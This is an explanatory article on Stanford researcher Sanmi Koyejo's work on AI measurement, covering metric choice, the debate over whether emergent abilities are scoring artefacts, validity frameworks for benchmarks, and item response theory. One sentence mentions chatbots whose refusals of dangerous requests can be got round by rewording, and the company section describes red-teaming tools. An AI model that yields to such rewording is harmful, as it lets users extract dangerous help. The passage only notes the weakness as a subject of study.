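# Sanmi Koyejo's public talks and interviews on trustworthy AI and measurement

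## Who is Sanmi Koyejo, and where has he set out his views?

Oluwasanmi (Sanmi) Koyejo is a computer scientist at Stanford University who studies how to measure what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do and how far people can rely on them. He leads the Stanford Trustworthy AI Research (STAIR) lab and has also worked for Meta since June 2026. Outside his field, he is known mostly for a 2023 paper, written with the Stanford students Rylan Schaeffer and Brando Miranda, on whether AI models really gain new abilities suddenly as they grow. The White House cited it in the 2024 Economic Report of the President. In more recent talks and interviews, he has argued more broadly for a science of measurement for AI.

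### From radio engineering to machine learning

Koyejo grew up in Lagos, studied electrical engineering at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, and then took a master's degree and a doctorate at the University of Texas. He meant to work on wireless communication, and took his first courses in machine learning (building programs that learn from data) to make better cognitive radios, which adapt to changing conditions. Then he and his first doctoral adviser decided they were a poor match, and he seriously considered leaving the programme. In The Africa I Know's *Sanmi Koyejo*, a 2022 interview, he treats the break as lucky: "I would not have picked machine learning if I had not failed." Astrobites' *Meet the AAS 248 Plenary Speakers*, from 2026, gives a shorter account that leaves out the adviser, in which he found machine learning the exciting part of the radio work and dropped the rest.

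After his doctorate, he spent three years at Stanford as a research associate in psychology, then started his own lab at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. There he worked on how to score classifiers, brain imaging, and ways to train one model across many machines even when some fail or come under attack. He then worked at Google, partly in Accra, Ghana, and returned to Stanford in September 2022.

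His rank at Stanford is slightly unclear. In July 2026 his home page, *Sanmi Koyejo*, still listed him as an assistant professor, as did Stanford RegLab's *Sanmi Koyejo* in September. In November, however, the announcement of his seminar *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) listed him as an associate professor. He may have been promoted in the autumn, or his title may have been mixed up with the one he holds at Illinois, where he is an adjunct associate professor. For now, assistant professor is the better-supported title.

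Since 2021 Koyejo has also been president of Black in AI, an organisation that supports Black researchers in the field. He told NJIT, his old university, that a few people came together around 2016 because each was the only Black person they knew working in AI. The group now has about 5,000 members. In *Sanmi Koyejo*, a first-person piece for Stanford's engineering school, he credits its mentoring with contributing to hundreds of university admissions a year. In making the case for the organisation, he argues that who takes part in research affects which questions researchers ask and where they apply the resulting tools. He was also general co-chair of the 2022 NeurIPS conference, one of the main meetings in machine learning, and sits on the board of the foundation behind it.

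### Virtue AI and the move to Meta

Koyejo founded Virtue AI with Bo Li and Dawn Song. The company sells security tools to businesses that use AI. Its automated red teaming software attacks a customer's AI system to find weak points before real attackers do, and its guardrails screen the system's inputs and outputs while people are using it. The company also sells tools for AI governance.

In June 2026 Meta hired Virtue AI's three founders and other members of its team into Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's AI division. According to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security*, which drew on an internal post, Li and Song report to Nat Friedman, an executive in that division, and Koyejo reports to Rob Fergus, who heads FAIR, Meta's fundamental research lab. Meta did not disclose the terms, and Axios described the deal as the hiring of a team rather than the purchase of a company.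 Two months later TIME's *Sanmi Koyejo* (2026), from its list of influential people in AI, predicted that he would play a crucial role in shaping FAIR, whose workforce Meta had cut heavily the previous autumn.

Koyejo is still at Stanford. In August 2026, Stanford Trustworthy AI Research listed him as its principal investigator, and TIME called him the lab's director.

Koyejo has commercial ties in the field he studies. His *Bio* lists research funding from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and an earlier post as a research scientist at Google DeepMind. He co-authored a large assessment of OpenAI's GPT models, co-founded a company that sells safety testing, and now works for a company that builds its own models. He also has philanthropic funding, and Schmidt Sciences' *Sanmi Koyejo* describes a project he leads under its programme on the science of trustworthy AI.

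### Model, scale, benchmark, metric

Four terms recur in nearly everything he says about AI.

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Given "The capital of France is", it assigns a high probability to "Paris". It can produce an answer, an essay or code by adding one fragment of a word at a time. ChatGPT runs on a language model.

Scale is the size of a model and of its training. Researchers measure it by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the amount of training text and the amount of computation. Larger models tend to perform better, and the argument over Koyejo's 2023 paper is about whether that improvement comes gradually or in leaps.

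A benchmark is a fixed set of test items for scoring and comparing models. GPQA, for example, consists of 448 multiple-choice questions in three scientific fields. In *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* (2025), Anka Reuel, a doctoral student in Koyejo's lab, uses GPQA to illustrate a common overreach. A score of 87% became a claim of "graduate-level reasoning", although in Reuel's view the questions do not test reasoning at all. Reuel and Koyejo are also two of the four writers of *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief on the same problem that criticizes companies for testing their models on narrow tasks and then overstating what the results mean.

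A metric is the rule that turns a model's answers into a score, and the choice of metric can decide which model looks better. As an invented example, suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, ten of whom have a disease, and is choosing between two classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories).

| Classifier | Ill people found | Ill people missed | Healthy people flagged | Accuracy | F-measure |
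| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: calls everyone healthy | 0 | 10 | 0 | 99.0% | 0 |
| B: flags 20 people | 8 | 2 | 12 | 98.6% | 0.53 |

Accuracy is the share of all 1,000 people whom the classifier sorts correctly. By that rule A wins, though it never finds a single patient. The F-measure combines precision (the share of flagged people who are ill, here 8 of 20) with recall (the share of ill people whom the classifier flags, 8 of 10). In terms of the counts in the table it is

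F = 2 × found ÷ (2 × found + missed + wrongly flagged),

which for B is 16 ÷ 30. By that rule B wins easily. Nothing about either program has changed between the two columns.

Koyejo's early research dealt with this sort of metric. Before it, according to The TWIML AI Podcast's *Metric Elicitation and Robust Distributed Learning with Sanmi Koyejo* (2020), researchers had no good understanding of how to build a system specifically to do well on the F-measure. Gradient descent, the standard training method, improves a model in small steps that reduce an average error. Accuracy is an average over individual cases, but the F-measure is not, so gradient descent does not apply to it directly. Koyejo and his collaborators got around this for almost any classification metric by having the model estimate a probability for each case and then choosing the cut-off that suits the metric. For accuracy,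 the best cut-off is one half. For the F-measure, it is half of the highest attainable F-measure, so it is never above one half, and the clinic flags people whom a program optimized for accuracy would miss.

### What he means by trustworthy AI

Koyejo uses "trustworthy" to cover several properties that a system needs before people can depend on it. One of his projects, on breast cancer screening, shows most of them. His group builds models to work in many hospitals, both rural and urban. Robustness means that a model keeps working when the patients or equipment differ from those in its training data, and when somebody tries to fool it. Fairness concerns whether its predictions are systematically different, or worse, for some groups of patients. Privacy matters because the data are medical records, so the group designs its tools to let hospitals keep the records to themselves.

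Reliability is the simplest of these properties and perhaps the one that language models most visibly lack. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026), about a workshop on AI evaluation, opens with systems that can solve a complex differential equation but may also answer that 2.11 is greater than 2.9. Safety covers both harm that a system causes unprompted and harm that people cause by misusing it. A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request until the user rewords it has both a safety problem and a robustness problem. Koyejo studies adversarial weaknesses like this one in his work with the Stanford Center for AI Safety.

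By 2025 Koyejo had made measurement the first of his lab's three research areas. Stanford Trustworthy AI Research's *Research Topics* (2025) lists AI measurement science, followed by trustworthy AI and society (which includes fairness, privacy and learning from human preferences), and then applications.

### What survives of his talks and interviews

The interviews are the best source for Koyejo's own words. The one with The Africa I Know is long and covers both his research and his life. The NJIT interview is shorter and undated, and deals mainly with bias and health care. Two more followed in 2026. Astrobites, a website about astronomy research, spoke to him ahead of his lecture to the American Astronomical Society on 15 June, and TIME published its profile on 27 August. Both quote him only a few sentences at a time, with the interviewer's paraphrase in between.

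Koyejo's longer recorded conversations include two interviews on The TWIML AI Podcast, a show about machine learning, on 27 February 2020 and 12 February 2024. The notes for the first episode are detailed and include a few quotations. The notes for the second, *Are Emergent Behaviors in LLMs an Illusion?*, are one paragraph in the podcast's words, so anyone who wants his phrasing has to go to the recording. Stanford HAI also offers a recording and a short abstract of the *Beyond Benchmarks* seminar of 19 March 2025.

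Three other talks are public as abstracts. *The Measurement and Mismeasurement of Trustworthy ML* (Koyejo, 2021) was live-streamed to a seminar at the University of California, Irvine, on 12 April 2021. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Koyejo, 2024) presented the 2023 paper at Mitsubishi Electric's research laboratories on 20 March 2024. *From Measurement to Meaning* (Koyejo, 2025) was an invited talk at a workshop of ICLR, another large machine learning conference. The abstracts are good evidence of what he set out to argue, but not of the examples he used or how he answered questions.

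Koyejo's big keynotes have left the least public record. His own list of appearances, Stanford University's *Tutorials & Talks*, includes a keynote on algorithmic fairness at a biomedical imaging symposium in April 2023 and three more keynotes in 2024. In June 2024 he spoke on "Predictability and Surprise in Language Model Benchmarks" at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, and on distribution shift at CHIL, a conference on machine learning for health. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. He spoke about it again in September at ECCV, a computer vision conference. The list links to recordings or slides for several older talks but not for these four, so it shows little more than their topics.

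Koyejo co-authored the 2023 paper and has presented it himself, but Stanford HAI's article on it quotes the lead author, Schaeffer. Schaeffer said there that "with bigger models, you get better performance" but that there is no evidence of a whole greater than its parts.

### From choosing a metric to asking for a science

Koyejo's public statements follow a fairly clear line. On the podcast in 2020 he said that his group could by then optimise "pretty much" any metric built from counts like those in the clinic table. To choose among those metrics, he proposed metric elicitation, a way of learning from experts which errors matter most to them. A year later, at Irvine, he warned that widely used measures of fairness can widen the gaps between groups and often conflict with one another. In 2022 he told The Africa I Know, "I like to think about the role of measurement", meaning how the quantities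 researchers choose to track shape the problems they see. The 2023 paper extended this concern to language models, claiming that many of their sudden new abilities come from the way researchers score them. By the HAI seminar of 2025 he wanted to replace a loose collection of benchmarks with a measurement science, and in 2026 he gave TIME a practical test for one: a hospital, a school district or a regulator should be able to ask whether an evaluation means anything in its own setting and "get an answer with an error bar". He was questioning metrics well before he applied those doubts to language models, though the progression looks tidier in hindsight than it can have been at the time, since his work on brain imaging and distributed training falls mostly outside it.

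## Why does he doubt that AI abilities appear suddenly?

Koyejo thinks many reported jumps in ability come from the way models are scored. He accepts that large language models can do things that small ones cannot, but he disputes charts on which an ability seems to appear suddenly at a certain size, because a metric that gives no credit for partial progress can produce such a chart from models that are improving steadily.

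### The claim he was answering

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definition of an emergent ability, which is one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. On a chart, performance stays near random guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs well above it.

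Arithmetic was the best-known example. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on problems such as three-digit addition until it reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA until it reached 68 billion. Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is stronger evidence that abilities appear unpredictably. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without a major redesign. Such cases worried safety researchers because a dangerous ability could appear just as unexpectedly.

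Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that scoring only perfect answers could make small gains look like a jump. On six tasks, they found that cross-entropy loss, which falls as a model gives more probability to the right answer, improved in small models whose scores had not moved. But they thought the scoring method was at best an incomplete explanation, partly because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which have no half-right answers to credit. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned the same suspicion into a mathematical model and tested it.

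### How steady progress can look like a jump

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or digits. Suppose it gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, and the correct answer is L tokens long. An exact-match metric gives one point if every token is right and nothing otherwise. Then

chance of an exact match = p^L

expected number of wrong tokens = L × (1 − p).

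For an answer of ten tokens:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of an exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three of the five errors, but the exact-match score only reaches 11%. A further increase to 0.99 removes fewer than two more errors and lifts the score to 90%. An extra percentage point of per-token accuracy adds about 0.02 percentage points to the exact-match score when accuracy is 0.5, and about four when it is 0.9.

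Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo assumed that the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow, as (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is negative. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct token, so the chance of an exact match on an answer of L tokens is exp(−L(N/c)^α). This function has no jumps, but on the usual chart, where each step along the horizontal axis multiplies the model's size, the curve stays near zero for a long way before it rises.

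In the formula, L only multiplies the loss, so a longer answer shifts the curve to the right without making it steeper. To go from 10% to 90% exact matches, a model has to cut its loss to about one twenty-second, whatever the length of the answer. If loss on the task halves with each tenfold increase in size, the model has to be roughly 28,000 times larger. The formula therefore explains very well why early progress is invisible, but it gives a steep rise only where loss on the task is already falling fast.

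Small test sets make early progress even harder to see. A model with p = 0.5 gets about one ten-token answer in a thousand exactly right. On a 100-question test it will score zero about 91% of the time, so a researcher may conclude that it cannot do the task. On 10,000 questions it would get about ten right.

The three researchers knew that real tokens are not independent and that error rates vary from token to token. They offered the model as an approximation whose curves resemble the published ones.

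Koyejo explained the idea without algebra in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), which Wired reprinted. For an addition problem, he said, one can ask "How well does it predict the first digit? Then the second?" He credited Schaeffer with the idea. The notes to his 2024 interview on The TWIML AI Podcast also contrast nonlinear metrics, which can give an illusion of rapid gains, with linear metrics, which show smooth improvement.

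### What the 2023 paper tested

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this most directly on GPT-3's arithmetic. They had four sizes of the model, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they counted only exact matches, performance on problems with four- and five-digit answers rose suddenly with model size. The jump disappeared when they rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

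This is good evidence because only the scoring changed, but the four models tested can't show much about whether performance improves smoothly with model size. OpenAI offered nothing between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap, and Wei and colleagues had placed GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition at 13 billion, within that gap.

They next looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks on which researchers had reported many emergent abilities. They used an existing "emergence score", which divides the overall change in performance by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. In a list that Jason Wei had annotated by hand, the number was 4, and two metrics accounted for over 92% of the cases. One was exact string match. The other was multiple-choice grade, which gives a point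 if the model puts the most probability on the correct option. (Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), written when the preprint came out, has 4 metrics out of 29. The final paper has 39.)

The 92% is weaker evidence than it seems, because it depends on how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics. A follow-up check on LaMDA is more convincing. On tasks where the model had shown jumps under multiple-choice grade, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answer.

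The paper also suggests that some jumps could be due to chance. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, some combinations will show a jump by luck. The paper puts the number of combinations at about a million. Those figures multiply to 88,000, but the concern applies with either number.

Finally, they deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images rebuilt to within a fixed error, an "ability" suddenly appeared for some cut-offs. They got a similar result by requiring a model to classify several handwritten characters in a row without a mistake. The choice of metric can therefore produce a jump, although this does not show whether it did so in any particular language model.

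The paper's conclusion that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages" is narrower than its title. The paper explicitly does not claim that language models cannot have such abilities. Koyejo was similarly careful in the abstract of his talk at Mitsubishi Electric, saying that emergent abilities "may not be a fundamental property of scaling AI models".

### When only the right answer counts

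Jason Wei, the 2022 paper's lead author, replied in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. His main objection is that for many tasks people care about an exact match. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. He argues that giving partial credit for 37 is unhelpful and that any rule for doing so would be arbitrary.

Koyejo and his co-authors can accept most of this. They wrote that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and an accountant should obviously prefer exact match. But they argue that a jump in exact-match scores need not mean the model itself changed abruptly. To some extent the two sides were answering different questions, since Wei was discussing when a model becomes useful and they were discussing whether it changed abruptly.

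Wei's other evidence is harder to explain by the choice of metric. When models transliterate words from the phonetic alphabet, the cross-entropy loss itself has a large kink. On some BIG-Bench tasks, metrics that give partial credit rise sharply at the same model size as the strict ones. On a few tasks, performance gets worse over several model sizes before it rises sharply. The exact-match formula cannot produce that last pattern from steady progress, since p^L always rises when p does. Alex Tamkin, then a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, raised a similar objection in Quanta Magazine, saying, "We can't say that all of these jumps are a mirage."

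### A smooth curve is not yet a forecast

Finding a smooth metric after the fact is much easier than predicting how the next model will perform. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University told Quanta that the 2023 paper does not explain which metrics will improve abruptly, or when, and that "in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable". Wei agreed that a smooth metric would matter a great deal if it could predict exact-match scores, but had seen no substantial evidence that one could.

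Koyejo and his co-authors took up this problem in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). They studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and followed the score through each step of its calculation. The model first assigns the correct answer a probability among everything it could write. The evaluator then keeps only the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. Accuracy is one if the correct option has the highest probability and zero otherwise.

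For each question, they measured the correlation between the score and the computation used in training. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the raw log-probability of the correct answer. That fell to 40% when the score was restricted to the listed options, and lower still when the score was accuracy.

Forecasting a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions requires forecasting how it will divide probability among specific wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a four-way question. It answers correctly if it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, giving each wrong option 0.2, but fails if it puts all 0.6 on one of them. These variations do not cancel out over many questions.

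Schaeffer and colleagues found that the Brier score does not restore predictability, because it also depends on the wrong options. This complicates the 2023 paper's use of the Brier score to make LaMDA's jumps disappear, since a metric can remove a jump and still be of little help in predicting how the next model will perform. Schaeffer and colleagues suggested forecasting every wrong option on every question separately, but did not show that this would work. Koyejo's later work on item response scaling laws takes a different approach to forecasting, borrowing from educational testing.

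Koyejo's FAccT keynote that June, "Predictability and Surprise in Language Model Benchmarks", had nearly the same title as a 2022 paper from the same conference, but with benchmarks in place of models. The paper, "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models", had helped popularize the idea that new abilities appear abruptly.

### Jumps that survive a better metric

Several later studies found abrupt changes even with continuous metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and plotted their scores against pretraining loss (the average error in predicting text) rather than model size. On eight of twelve datasets, performance improved from the start. On the other four, made up of exam questions and mathematical word problems, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2,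 then climbed. For the exam questions, they found the same pattern with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score.

Performance rises gradually after the threshold, so this is more a bend than a leap. Extrapolation still fails, because the flat part of the curve can't be used to predict where the rise will begin. Schaeffer and colleagues had also found that the Brier score, among other metrics, breaks the link between performance and scale, so this result does not show that the underlying log-probability bends too.

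Most scaling charts have one training run at each model size. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small models, varying only the random starting point among models of the same size, and tested whether they could add longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes, the models split into two clusters, one that had learned the task and one that had not. The split remained when the researchers replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure of error.

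They found the same pattern in a larger language model. They reset part of a 500-million-parameter model 80 times and retrained it on a mixture that was one-tenth multiple-choice exam questions. Some runs scored near zero because they had not learned the answer format, while others did at least as well as guessing. A model three times the size consistently reached that level. On this account, the chance of a successful run rises gradually with scale, but each run either succeeds or fails. The jumps are therefore real, though the model size at which one appears depends partly on luck.

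In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed small models, of 14 to 410 million parameters, through training and tested simple skills such as continuing a repeated sequence. The probability of the correct next token stayed very low, then rose sharply over a short stretch of training. The jump coincided with the model learning which earlier tokens to draw on (its attention pattern). When they copied the new attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump, they recovered most of the missing performance. Larger models learned the patterns earlier and more reliably.

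This is probably the most serious challenge to the 2023 argument, which depends on the probability of a single token changing smoothly. But these jumps occurred during training, in tiny models, and mostly on one prompt at a time. An average over thousands of such skills, each appearing at a different time, could still be smooth. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had discussed a version of this idea and called it very interesting. They also allowed that some abilities might appear abruptly while others only seem to.

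### Would anyone see general AI coming?

The boldest conclusion drawn from the 2023 paper appeared in a Stanford HAI article, which said nobody need worry about accidentally stumbling onto artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The article quoted Schaeffer as saying, "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." The quote is from Schaeffer, not Koyejo, and the paper does not argue for this claim.

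The paper also doesn't imply that people will see an ability coming. To do that, someone must already be tracking a graded measure of the ability and know what value of that measure matters. Suppose that breaking into a computer network takes ten steps and a single failure ends the attempt. A model that manages each step 80% of the time succeeds in 11% of attempts, and one that manages each step 99% of the time succeeds in 90%. The damage depends on the success rate of the whole attempt, and the smooth improvement in individual steps helps only people who were measuring them.

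It is also unclear how much of what people care about depends smoothly on the probability of each token. A presenter who took a Stanford reading group through the paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo in March 2026 raised this doubt and pointed out that abrupt transitions are common in mathematics and statistics. The presenter also questioned whether the paper's argument extends to reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn from rewards. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives a reason to take that seriously. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss is an excellent tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that teaches models to write code and solve science problems.

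A more modest version of Schaeffer's claim holds up: graded metrics and large test sets can give earlier warning by revealing progress that pass-or-fail scores miss. The 2023 paper recommends roughly this for forecasting.

### Steady with scale, fast on the calendar

Even if ability improves smoothly with scale, new abilities could still arrive quickly. The charts in this dispute plot ability against model size or computation, not time, so a company that scales up quickly or finds a better way to train can move far along a smooth curve in a few months.

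FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, went from nearly unsolved to solved in 14 months. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The benchmark gives credit only for a correct final answer, so some of the steepness may come from the metric, as Koyejo would suspect. That makes little difference to a mathematician who wanted the problems solved. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration more broadly, on three of four capability metrics, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

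Pretraining loss, the smooth quantity in Koyejo's argument, has also started to fall faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models for the evaluation organisation METR. They found that the loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms per token, the chance of exactly predicting a typical ten-token passage grows by about 25% a year at the older rate and almost fivefold a year at the newer one.

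A bend in progress over calendar time does not refute smooth scaling. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, gw argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once, so the bend is mostly catching up. The acceleration also depends on the measure. Two broad indices of AI capability show no matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), which covers a METR note of 5 December. METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how well models use additional output tokens.

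## What would a science of AI measurement look like?

Koyejo's argument about sudden jumps is one case of a broader complaint that AI researchers rarely establish what a test measures or what conclusions its scores support. In the abstract for his March 2025 Stanford seminar, *Beyond Benchmarks*, he said that fixed sets of test questions have problems with efficiency, reliability and relevance to real use. He proposed borrowing from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures qualities such as knowledge and intelligence. At an ICLR workshop the following month, he objected to "grand claims" about general intelligence based on narrow exams.

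He put it more plainly to Astrobites before his June 2026 lecture to astronomers: "Passing the benchmark is not the same thing as doing science." He granted that benchmarks help researchers compare systems and track progress. But scientists want understanding, he said, and a good score on prepared problems does not show that a model can provide it. Earlier that year he had told Stanford HAI that AI needs a measurement science like those in physics and education, and that "right now, it simply doesn't exist."

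Koyejo's most concrete demand is that a hospital or regulator get an error bar. He told TIME that every other field that certifies anything already has an equivalent, such as the biomarkers in clinical trials, which researchers have shown to predict outcomes. This is a little generous to the other fields. Psychologists have tested intelligence for more than a century and are still working on the validity of their tests, as he notes in one of his own papers.

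Much of the work now happens at AIMS, a Stanford lab for AI measurement. The lab lists 28 pieces of work in *Research*, and its textbook is *AI Measurement Science* (2025), by Sang Truong and Koyejo. Truong, a doctoral student in Koyejo's lab, is also first author of most of the technical papers below.

### From an exam score to a claim about reasoning

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports an interpretation of a score. It is therefore a property of a claim rather than a test, and one benchmark can support some claims but not others. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a paper with Koyejo as a senior author, turns this idea into a procedure.

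An evaluator first states the claim exactly, then decides whether it concerns a criterion or a construct. A criterion can be measured directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular algebra textbook, while a construct, such as mathematical reasoning, can only be inferred. The evaluator then compares the claim with what the test measured and lists the evidence needed to support the claim, requiring more evidence the further the claim goes beyond the measurement.

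The framework's main example is again GPQA. Suppose a developer reports high accuracy on the benchmark's biology, physics and chemistry questions and claims that its model can reason in general. Reasoning is a construct, so the claim needs all five kinds of evidence in the framework.

| Kind of validity | Question | What GPQA offers for a claim of general reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content | Do the questions cover the subject? | Experts wrote them, but only for three sciences |
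| External | Would the result hold in other settings and formats? | No comparison with other science tests |
| Criterion | Does the score match or predict an accepted outside standard? | Human experts' scores, but no link to real graduate exams or later performance |
| Construct | Does the test capture reasoning, and only reasoning? | Some agreement with other question-answering tests, but none shown with other tests of reasoning |
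| Consequential | What happens when people act on the claim? | An employer might replace workers with an unsuitable system |

Construct validity is the hardest kind of validity to show. The evaluator has to check that the questions reflect the parts of reasoning, that scores correlate with other measures of reasoning, and that the scores do not simply follow something else, such as memory. GPQA tried to rule out mere look-up by testing people who could use Google, but those people had a time limit, which makes them a poor comparison for a machine.

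The claim that the model can answer multiple-choice science questions is much easier to defend. GPQA measures that directly, so the evaluator mainly has to show that the questions cover the three subjects and that the result holds for similar questions. A similar proposal, Wallach, Desai and colleagues' *Position* (2025), starts from a concept and works towards a measurement. Salaudeen and colleagues also allow evaluators to start from an existing score and look for the claims it can support. That seems more useful for a regulator, who usually has to rely on tests that companies have already run. The EU's AI Act, for instance, lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models pose systemic risk.

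The framework is better at exposing weak claims than at establishing strong ones. Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that its ratings are subjective, and for GPQA they considered only the evidence in the benchmark's own paper. A claim about a construct also needs what psychologists call a nomological network, a map of how constructs relate to one another and to things people can observe, and nobody has an explicit one for AI.

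### Separating the model from the questions

Even a perfectly valid test can give a misleading score if the questions happen to be easy. Item response theory deals with this by estimating the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. Two invented models show why this matters:

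| | Questions of difficulty 0 | Questions of difficulty 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A, ability 1 | 73% | 27% |
| Model B, ability 0 | 50% | 12% |

Model A is better than model B on both the hard and the easy questions. But if one laboratory tests A on the hard questions and another tests B on the easy ones, A's raw average is 27% and B's is 50%, so B appears better. Koyejo told Stanford University (2025) that some models "may do better or worse just by luck of the draw."

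To use the theory, evaluators first have many models answer the questions and find the abilities and difficulties that best explain the results. This is calibration. They can then score a new model with far fewer questions by choosing each one to suit its performance so far. A question on which the model has a chance p of success carries p(1 − p) units of information about its ability, which is greatest when p is one half. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly

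1 / √(sum of p(1 − p) over the questions asked).

If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of fifty questions correctly, the standard error is 0.28. If the chance is 98%, the standard error rises to about 1.0, which is too large to tell models A and B apart.

This is the kind of error bar Koyejo wants, but it is only part of what he promised the hospital. It covers uncertainty from the choice and number of questions. Whether the questions resemble the hospital's work is a matter of validity, which adding more questions can't settle.

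In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025), Truong, Tu and colleagues tested the approach on 172 language models and 217,268 questions from 22 datasets. (Truong began the project as an intern at Virtue AI, Koyejo's company.) In one experiment, they scored a model on 50 questions and used the result to predict which of 50 others it would get right. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a method ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong. Predictions from the Rasch model reached 0.78, while those from the average score reached 0.50, no better than guessing.

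That comparison overstates the Rasch model's advantage. An average score assigns the same probability to every question, so it cannot rank a model's questions, and its result should be near 0.50. In a more convincing experiment, they drew 50 easy and 50 hard sets of 100 questions for each dataset and scored a model left out of the calibration. The average score changed with the set's difficulty, while the Rasch estimates stayed around the value from the full dataset.

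Choosing questions adaptively reduced the number needed for 95% reliability by 53% on average and by up to 86%. These figures come from 200 simulated test-takers designed to fit the Rasch model, so the savings with real AI models may be smaller.

Calibration takes a lot of computation because dozens of models must answer every new question. Truong and colleagues therefore trained a program to predict a question's difficulty from its wording. They call this amortized calibration, and it fitted the data about as well as ordinary calibration. They also trained a language model to write new questions of a requested difficulty. On a safety benchmark, ability estimates from the generated questions correlated at 0.81 with estimates from the original questions, though this was across only eight models, which had not been used in calibration.

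### Finding broken questions

The same statistics can help find faulty questions. If one overall score sums up a model's ability, models that do well overall should be more likely to get any given question right. When better models tend to fail a question, something may be wrong with it.

In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to nine benchmarks. Reviewers, including doctors and a native Thai speaker, checked the 50 most suspicious questions in each. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of those questions had real flaws. One question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, asked for the cost in dollars of 20 popsicles at $0.25 and four ice cream bars at $0.50. The automatic grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". A safety question in slang asked for a story about a "bird", meaning a woman, and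 models that wrote about actual birds scored better.

Errors like these can change rankings. When other researchers removed the bad questions from GSM8K in an earlier revision, the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-last to second.

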